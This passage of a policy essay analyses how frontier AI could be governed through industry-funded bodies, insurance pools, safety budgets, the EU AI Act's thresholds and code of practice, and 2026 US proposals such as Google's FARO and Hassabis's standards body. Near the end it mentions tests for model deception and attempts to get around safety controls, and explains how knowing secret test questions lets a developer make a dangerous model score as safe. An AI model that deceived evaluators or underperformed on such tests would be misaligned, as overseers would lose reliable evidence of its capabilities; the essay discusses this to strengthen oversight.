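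Such a pool would give developers a financial reason to want their competitors to be careful. But a serious AI accident could frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry, so members might all lose money at once and be unable to pay what they had promised. The nuclear pool was less exposed to this risk because customers still needed electricity after Three Mile Island. Collecting the money in advance would be safer but would tie it up for years.

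Catastrophe bonds are one way to set money aside before a disaster. Investors put money in a trust and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that raising money this way is expensive and that such bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government fund for losses that nobody else can cover. Developers above a size threshold would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they were. For one kind of disaster, the basic calculation would be

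fee = probability of the disaster × loss if it happens

so a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster would add $10 million to the fee. The probability would depend partly on effective compute, which is the number of FLOP multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods.

Developers would want to understate the risk. Trout's main answer is to leave a developer's own estimate out of the calculation of its fee, and to make sure that most respondents are independent experts. He would also pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In its standard form, the score for an answer is

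score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

If 30 percent of respondents choose a probability of one in 10,000 and respondents had predicted that 20 percent would, that answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The method relies on people tending to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each expects an honest answer to score well. But a developer might exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, and testing it would be especially hard for disasters that have never happened.

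The fee he proposes would at least vary with the risk. He points out that the government's old indemnity fee for nuclear plants depended only on their maximum power, so it was the same for a badly run plant as for a well-run one of equal size.

### A minimum safety budget

Thomas's April 2026 list of possible SRO rules includes a minimum share of revenue that developers must spend on safety. This money would pay for preventing accidents rather than compensating victims. At a hypothetical 3 percent, a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion would have to spend $1.2 billion on safety. But a company can train a frontier model before it earns any revenue, in which case it would not have to spend anything. A minimum share of computing power would cover that case. If the share were 5 percent, a company that used 10²⁷ FLOP in a year for training and research would have to use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP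 for safety work.

Both versions depend on the definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some respects and easier to sell. If members of the industry body wrote the definition, they could probably meet even a high percentage by relabeling work they already do, so the supervisor would need to approve the definition as well as the percentage. Spending is also a poor measure of results, since a developer could meet the minimum with research that did not improve safety.

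A shared research fund might avoid some of the relabeling. Trout would return some of his fees to the industry through quadratic financing, which rewards projects that several developers support. A project's total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, or $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project receives (√4)² = 4, or $4 million, with no public money. Developers would therefore have a reason to fund work that is useful to all of them, though they could also agree to support each other's projects just to collect the subsidy. Trout recognizes this danger and says the scheme would need defenses against it.

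### Who should set the amount

Suppose a model causes $20 billion in damage and its developer can pay $2 billion from its own funds. Victims or taxpayers would bear $17 billion if the developer had to carry $1 billion of insurance, and $8 billion if it had to carry $10 billion. Developers would pay the extra premiums, so an industry body would tend to set the requirement too low, as with brokers' capital. A pooled fund would do little to change this, because although its members have reason to police each other, each still owes less if the pool is small.

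Established developers might prefer a high figure if it kept competitors out. If $5 billion of insurance cost 1 percent of the cover each year, the $50 million premium would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earned $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earned $500 million. Weil argues that the industry can easily afford premiums in proportion to its risks, and that if a company cannot, the insurance is working as intended. This argument is persuasive when the premium reflects the company's own risk, but less so when insurers charge a newcomer more because they know little about it.

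Reducing the requirement for small developers would help them compete, but would leave victims with less if a small developer caused an accident. How much compensation the public should give up for more competition is not a technical question, which is a good reason for a legislature to set the required amount, or at least to give the supervisor a formula for setting it. An AI body should also need the supervisor's approval to raise it.

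The best argument for involving the industry is that it may price the risk better. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risk to study how accidents could happen, inspect developers and pay for safety research, because they would have too little accident data to rely on. They would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, so they would not need to compete for customers by being lenient. Trout and colleagues favor a mutual in which frontier developers insure each other, with traditional insurers providing expertise and some of the money.

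Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would do this well. Cyber insurers lacked good data on attacks, relied on questionnaires and often based premiums on a company's revenue or industry instead of its security. They failed to anticipate the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some of these problems would be smaller with frontier developers. Cyber insurers avoided intrusive inspections partly because customers could switch to competitors, but a compulsory pool with a dozen members could inspect each one closely.

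The lack of data would remain, and it is a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear power. Engineers in 1957 had never seen a commercial reactor melt down, but they knew the physics of how one could. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends nuclear power as the closest precedent for AI liability, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison. The event to insure is also hard to define, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If someone uses an AI model to find a software flaw and then attacks a hospital, the hospital may never learn that a model was involved.

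However, better pricing would not justify letting the industry set the amount of cover. In nuclear power, Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) determine how much cover an operator must carry, while insurers decide what to charge for it. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million in cover, according to the NRC. An AI mutual could likewise charge one developer twice as much as another if it judged that developer twice as risky, but it would have no power to reduce the cover either must carry. The self-regulatory body could write the test protocols that the mutual used to compare developers.

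### Where the comparison with capital fails

A broker's capital protects customers against financial loss. If the broker fails and its remaining assets cover what it owes, customers get their money back and are roughly where they started. Money cannot do this for people who die in an epidemic that a model helped someone cause. Thomas similarly argues that some AI harms are irreversible and largely impossible to compensate, and concludes that regulation has to apply before release.

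The damage from a catastrophe would also far exceed any likely fund. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new rules. At that figure, 10,000 deaths come to $130 billion, eight times the whole nuclear pool. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He accepts that insurance would not give developers enough reason to prevent a disaster of that size, because the insurer would go bankrupt too and so has little reason to charge for the risk. He proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. He also argues that precautions against smaller accidents, such as better security against theft of a model, reduce the risk of the largest ones. This is plausible for stolen models, but less so for dangers that smaller accidents don't reveal.

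Capital also gives a warning that liability cover does not. A broker can calculate its capital every day from market prices, and the SEC's rule makes it stop doing business when it has too little. A developer's insurance could remain in force while its newest model became much more dangerous. An insurer could require a new assessment after a major training run, as Weil suggests, but it would rely on the same uncertain safety tests as the regulator. Cover should therefore supplement the government's power to stop a release, and a developer whose model fails a test should not be able to release it by carrying more insurance.

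Money available during an accident could still limit the damage. The NRC requires $1.06 billion of property insurance so that an operator can afford to stabilize a damaged reactor. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep funds for shutting down a runaway system, tracing stolen model weights and helping hospitals or utilities repair their software. The supervisor could base the amount on the cost of a practice exercise, which is much easier to estimate than the cost of a catastrophe.

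## The EU AI Act: thresholds in law, technical detail in private standards

Since 1985 the European Union has regulated many products much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates the training of plant staff. A law sets the essential requirements, for example that a toy for a child under three must have no parts small enough to swallow. Private bodies then write harmonised standards, which describe a way to meet those requirements. A manufacturer that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it meets the requirements.

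Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write the European standards for AI. Their members are the national standards institutes of more than 30 countries. Experts from companies do much of the drafting, and the institutes vote on the result. Neither association can inspect or fine companies, so each has only part of an SRO's power.

Every harmonised standard starts with a request in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, specifies the legal requirements the standard should cover. The Commission monitors the drafting but does not write the text, according to its *General FAQ*. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

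The toy standard turns the requirement about swallowing into a test. A part is too small if it fits inside a cylinder 31.7 millimeters wide. The law does not contain this figure, so in practice a private body set the threshold. Few people object, because doctors can check the figure against the size of a child's throat. A figure for acceptable bias in hiring, or for acceptable risk of a cyberattack, would be much harder to check.

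### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The Act itself lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and serving as a safety component in certain products. General-purpose models include the large language models that frontier developers train. The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers.

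Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure Thomas proposed for the United States. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would just exceed the EU threshold.

The figure creates only a presumption because the legal test is whether the model has "high impact capabilities". Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer can then argue that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. This addresses some of the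 weaknesses of counting FLOP, since a small but dangerous model does not automatically escape.

Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Standards bodies and developers cannot change it. Under the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), either institution can block a change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

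Government control of the threshold does not ensure that anyone updates it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then developed. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, dated July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A threshold that is too low mostly wastes effort by putting extra duties on models that are no longer exceptional, but it also spreads the regulator's staff over more companies.

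The Commission can change a lower threshold without giving Parliament or the Council a veto, because the figure is in its guidelines and not in the Act. The guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

### What the Act leaves to the standards

The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms. Article 9 requires a provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that follow harmonised standards, so CEN and CENELEC have considerable room to decide what "acceptable" and "appropriate" mean in practice.

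Suppose an AI system shortlists 40 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 32 of every 100 women. The system would pass a standard that required the women's rate to be at least 80 percent of the men's, since 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, but would fail one that required 90 percent. An engineer can calculate the ratio but has no special knowledge of how much inequality the law should allow. The drafters could avoid setting a minimum ratio by telling each provider to choose and document its own, but then each provider would be deciding how much inequality to allow.

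The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, and argued that much of the real rulemaking would happen in the standards bodies. Supporters usually answer that the Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, or publish it with restrictions. It has sometimes done so, as in 2015, when it withheld the presumption from the part of a standard on earth-moving machines that dealt with the driver's view.

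The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption as a harmonised standard. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 41* lists when it may do this. The standards bodies must have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that does not comply with the request or pays too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission must also have published no reference to a harmonised standard on the subject and not expect to publish one within a reasonable period. A missed deadline is therefore not enough by itself, because the standards bodies can say that the standard is nearly finished. If the Commission later publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its own specification.

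FERC has no power over grid standards comparable to the Commission's power to issue common specifications. But the Commission can use that power only as a last resort, and a provider that doesn't follow a common specification can still comply with the Act by showing that its alternative is at least equivalent.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard yet covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Until a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

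Article 56 required the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate the drafting of such a code. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most came from universities and research organizations. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society and academia could comment on the drafts, and the developers also met separately with the experts. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

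The developers therefore did not write the code, although they had many chances to influence it. The Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused them of having conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

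That chapter sets out detailed procedures. A developer must write a safety framework, test its models for specified risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, and send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. But the code leaves each developer to set the level of risk at which it must stop. The developer defines its own "risk tiers", mostly by what a model can do, and explains which it considers acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and it promises not to release a model whose risks it has found unacceptable.

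Two developers could follow this procedure carefully, each using a measurable tier and reporting it honestly, and still make opposite decisions about releasing models with the same capabilities. One might withhold any model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon, while the other might withhold a model only if it can help an expert design a new weapon.

In the EU, experts appointed by the government wrote the procedure and each company chooses its own threshold. This is almost the reverse of brokerage, where the SEC sets the minimum capital and FINRA writes most of the rules on conduct. The drafters had good reason to be cautious, since nobody could have defended a precise figure for acceptable biological risk in 2025, and a bad figure can be hard to remove from a code. However, a developer under pressure from competitors has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. The code could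 have reduced this problem without precise figures by describing a few capabilities that no developer may release without stated safeguards.

The code similarly sets no minimum share of revenue or computing power that developers must devote to managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret one of the code's commitments, explains that developers must give the people who manage this risk "appropriate" staff, funds, information and computing power. The Act also does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a reserve, so the EU has no equivalent of a capital requirement for AI.

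The AI Office can challenge a developer's choices. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, supported by a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, which is harder because the Act does not define how much risk is too much.

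A harmonised standard could eventually replace the code and would have more legal force. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Replacing the code could shift responsibility for the details from experts whom the Commission chose to private committees whose members it does not choose, while giving developers who follow the standard stronger legal protection. If the EU takes that step, it should probably define acceptable risk in its request to CEN and CENELEC instead of leaving that to their committees.

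### How far EU law allows delegation

The main EU ruling on delegation to private bodies is *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority ran the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. It had let two private bodies manage a fund that used levies on steelmakers to subsidize imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that a public institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

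The High Authority had kept the right to refuse to approve some of the bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough. *Meroni* is stricter here than the American private nondelegation doctrine, under which the main question is whether an agency has the final say. Under *Meroni*, letting a private body choose the acceptable level of risk could be a problem even if a public authority had to approve the choice.

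The Court of Justice has never struck down a harmonised standard under *Meroni*, partly because the Commission decides whether to publish the standards' references and partly because the standards are formally voluntary. Critics reply that using another method costs so much that most companies have no real choice. A standard that determined how much discrimination is acceptable would be easier to challenge than one that gives the width of a cylinder.

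*James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) strengthened the critics' argument. A builder had used crushed stone under a youth center in Dublin, and the floors and walls cracked because the stone contained a mineral that swells. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, which a private body had written. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes a reference to it. The judges stressed that the Commission requests and monitors such standards. They also held that the standard did not determine whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract, so following a standard does not protect a company from every lawsuit.

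In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The standards bodies sold these texts, and the Commission refused on copyright grounds. The Court ruled that the nonprofits were entitled to the copies because people must be able to read the law that affects them. It did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted.

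The ruling could complicate AI testing. If a standard contained the questions from a test for biological-weapons capability, publishing it would let developers train their models on the answers and might inform an attacker. EU law on access to documents has an exception for public security, but it would be simpler to publish the method and passing score in the standard and have a public body hold the questions.

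### The late standards and the Omnibus

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards on May 22, 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The standards were due by the end of April 2025.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission requests standards | May 22, 2023 |
| Original deadline for the standards | April 30, 2025 |
| Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties | November 19, 2025 |
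| Omnibus takes effect | July 27, 2026 |
| Original start of duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission announces the first published reference | October 19, 2026 |
| New start for listed high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 |
| New start for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The JRC, the Commission's research center, found in 2024 that committees were struggling to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover, partly because they could not simply copy existing global standards. Those mostly help an organization manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

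The Omnibus postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses, such as hiring and education, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. In it, Parliament and the Council blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had not set up their authorities. The effect will last longer, because a system already on the market when the duties begin generally does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without complying.

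The Commission had proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was sensible, because under the Commission's plan companies could have postponed their own duties by drafting the standards slowly. There is no good evidence that they did so before 2026, but a legislature should not give them the incentive.

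Common specifications were meant for this situation, but the Omnibus lists them as late too. Writing them would have required much of the same expertise as writing the standards, and the Commission could expect the standards to arrive eventually. The power to replace a private body's work is therefore much less useful to a government that has not kept a draft and the staff to finish it.

The first reference was for EN 18286, a standard on quality management. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), an update from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. That article covers a provider's internal procedures, such as how it manages data and who is accountable for what. The standard does not specify how accurate a system must be or how much bias is acceptable. Reaching even this stage took about three years and five months from the Commission's request.

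The code of practice took a little over nine months from the experts' appointment, and the EU did not postpone the duties the code supports. The comparison is too favorable to the code, which has less legal force and does not set the hardest thresholds. Still, the code's speed is some evidence that a small group with a public mandate can write technical rules faster than an open industry committee, which weakens the argument that only a private body can move fast enough for AI.

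### Who sits on the committees

The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* reproduces, encourages balanced representation in the drafting of standards, including small companies and consumer groups. But Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55 percent of the 143 members it identified on the joint committee on AI represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent universities and 9 percent civil society, according to an unsigned article, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. These figures don't show whose arguments prevailed, and some company experts may have favored strict rules. Still, a large developer can afford to attend meetings for years far more easily than a charity can.

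Outsiders also struggle to check what happened. The campaigners complained that CEN and CENELEC published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and bound participants to confidentiality. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) answered that transparency is a key principle for standards organizations and part of their code of conduct. That does not really address the complaint, which was about what the two organizations published.

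The group then took its case to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot compel the Commission to act. On November 27, 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission's power to reject standards is a weaker safeguard when committees work in secret. If a committee considered a stricter limit on bias and dropped it because companies objected, the final text may not show this, and the Commission's reviewers would have to find out for themselves. Rejecting a standard also forces providers to wait longer for one or prove compliance in some other way. After *James Elliott*, the Commission began to check standards more closely, and industry groups soon complained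 about a backlog. The supervisor of an AI self-regulatory body would face the same pressure to accept a mediocre test protocol when developers were waiting to release their models. The supervisor could resist more easily if it had a seat at the drafting meetings and the statute required the body to publish its drafts, votes and members' employers.

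## Google's, Hassabis's and the Treasury's plans for an AI regulator funded by industry

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act, so in 2026 American officials dealt with worrying models one at a time. Developers complained that they could not predict what the government would ask for next, and some of their leaders began calling for a permanent regulator.

### The June order and the export controls

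In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, a model whose hacking skills alarmed the White House. Officials spent months preparing an executive order that would require an extended government review of new models. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Trump's adviser David Sacks persuaded him to drop the order in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then urged Trump to sign a slimmer version.

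The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. A developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count, so the government sets the threshold, but a developer whose model crosses it is not required to do anything.

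FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down". Bessent answered that it struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". The administration finished the voluntary framework by early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

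The order also stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized compulsory licensing or preclearance, but this did not limit the government's powers under other laws. Later in June, officials used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that these measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook. Adam Thierer wrote in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

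In effect, officials were deciding which models were too dangerous to release freely, and developers had no published test or passing score to prepare for. An industry body could tell developers in advance what they had to pass, and it would give them a say in setting those requirements.

### Google's frontier AI regulatory organization

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published on June 25, 2026, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. It cites Thomas's April article and the examples of FINRA and NERC. Industry would fund FARO, and its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not give the proportions. A federal department, which could be Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise FARO and hold an "ultimate veto".

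The FARO would keep a collection of standards and benchmarks for building, testing and deploying frontier models, and would work on them with government experts. It could also base safety rules on the practices of the Frontier Model Forum and on national and international standards. Most of this is technical standard-setting, but a deployment standard could easily include a binding threshold. Google does not say whether the FARO could set such a threshold on its own.

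Until these standards exist, each developer would publish its own safety framework, listing tiers of risk and the precautions it will take at each tier. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Each company would choose its own threshold, as under the EU's code of practice, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every audit.

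Google's rules for the audits also favor the company under review. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and plan corrections before they finished the report. Only the FARO would receive it. Google wants to protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers, which are good reasons to withhold parts of a report but weaker reasons to withhold all of it. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) calls for public summaries with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets.

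It is also unclear how much of this would be compulsory. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Google's announcement of the plan, describes the audits as voluntary. In the white paper, developers "could" hire auditors at first, and the law might later require audits of their models against the FARO's standards.

### Who decides which developers belong

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests starting with the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP that other regulations use as a placeholder, although it considers a FLOP count both too broad and too narrow. The line is certainly easy to stay under. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data takes about

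6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and falls just short. With 34 trillion tokens it would take 1.02 × 10²⁶ and its developer would have to join, though the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

Google therefore wants a capability test to replace the count promptly. The test would measure whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Either the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department, or the FARO would write the test.

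The choice between NIST and the FARO matters because the FARO's members could gain from making a test broader or narrower. Suppose the FARO has six members who split a $300 million budget equally, at $50 million each. If its new test brought in four smaller developers, each founding member would pay $30 million instead, and four competitors would have to pay for audits. But the founders might prefer a narrow test if they sold cheaper models that they wanted to keep outside the rules. For example, a test could count only models that carry out an entire cyberattack unaided, which would exclude a model that completes nine of the ten steps. Engineers could defend either version on technical grounds, so the supervisor might not notice that the members had chosen the one that suited them.

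NIST would have no fees or votes at stake. It might be slower and would probably still need the developers' advice. But the June order gave the NSA a similar decision about hacking ability, so the government evidently thinks it can draw such a line. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supports an industry body, but wrote in the Washington Examiner that its members should not control who belongs. He worries about capture because the body might begin with only a handful of companies. Thomas would also leave the line to the supervisor. Deleting "or the FARO" from Google's proposal would remove most of the problem, provided the FARO could not redraw the line through its other rules.

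### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. He argues that companies are advancing AI faster than anyone can understand it, and that the United States should set up a standards body. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea.

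Hassabis would give the body more control over membership than Google would. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and update both regularly. The voluntary review before release would become compulsory once it had proved "effective and robust". It would then apply to every frontier model deployed in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Models that scored below the Frontier-class threshold would be exempt.

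The assessment protocols are technical standards. They would cover hacking, biological threats and other dangers, and would include tests for deception and attempts to get around safety controls. The body would at first write them in consultation with developers, and might revise them every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep the questions secret from developers.

Keeping the test questions secret matters because a developer that knows them can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a test consists of 200 software flaws and the model can exploit 140 of them, or 70 percent. A developer that knows which flaws are in the test can train the model to fail on them. The score might drop to 10 percent while the model remains just as good at exploiting other flaws. The body would therefore have to hide the questions even from its own industry directors, which Hassabis does not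 discuss.

Two of the body's other decisions would become binding once review was compulsory. The Frontier-class line would determine which developers the law covered, and the passing score which models they could sell. Hassabis gives no figure for either, and he does not say who would decide that the review was ready to become compulsory. Congress would have to pass a law to make it so, but would probably rely heavily on the body's account of how well its tests worked.

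Quarterly revisions would make these thresholds hard to supervise because each new benchmark could change which models the rules cover and which pass. The SEC took more than a quarter to approve FINRA's recent day-trading rules, but a supervisor with its own testing staff might approve a revision in two or three weeks.

Like the June order, Hassabis's plan sets a maximum review period, "up to 30 days", but no minimum, so a developer could submit its model two days before release and still comply. That hardly matters while the process is voluntary, but a compulsory version would need a minimum period, and developers racing to release their models would want a short one.

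The plan's most powerful provision, described in a single clause, would let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that or what the slowdown would restrict. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treated this as one of the body's two main powers, along with screening models. A slowdown could, for example, set a binding limit on the computing power used for each training run, which would have large commercial effects. A company that had just finished a run at the limit would keep its lead, while a competitor planning a bigger run would lose its chance to catch up. Both might sit on the board that voted on the limit. The public would also have an interest in when the slowdown ended. These are strong reasons to let the body warn that a slowdown is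 needed but give only the government the power to order one.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis would both accept that a failed test can keep a model off the market, but they disagreed about who should make that decision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, to have the power to block releases from the agency's first day.

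### The Treasury plan and the draft order

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped write a similar plan, under which an independent regulator would vet models and report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook wrote that the plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger joint role in setting safety standards. Wiles was reviewing it, but the president had not yet seen it.

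Including banks would have made this plan different from the other two. Banks would lose money if a model helped criminals break into their systems, so they would have reason to insist on strict tests of hacking ability. They would have less reason to care about tests for biological weapons, and no special knowledge of them. If Congress wanted potential victims to help write the standards, it would need to add hospitals and public health officials for those tests.

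Eastland and Cook could not establish what the tests would be, who would fund the regulator or what the SEC would do. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) suggested that the SEC was the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. This is mistaken, since FERC certifies and supervises NERC under the Federal Power Act. The SEC has long experience supervising such bodies, but its authority over them concerns securities. Congress would have to pass a law before an SEC-supervised body could bind AI developers, and it could instead give the supervisory role to an agency that knows more about weapons or computing. Hoefer suggests the Commerce Department, with help from NIST and CAISI.

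By late August, officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, describes a public-private organization that would supervise the release of models, and also reports that progress had stalled. An executive order could have set up a voluntary body, but without statutory authority it could not have given that body legal power over companies. Hoefer thinks a voluntary start would be sensible, and notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983.

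Opposition from other technology executives seems to have stopped the plan. According to Hindustan Times, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each told Trump they were worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July. In early September, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was still considering two models for a regulator, but Trump did not agree to set up the industry-funded group. By then, *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* in The Straits Times described significant new policy as unlikely before the elections.

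Bessent himself sounded wary that month, telling a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On September 29 technology executives instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House, The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reported, and some developers were planning a standards body without the government.

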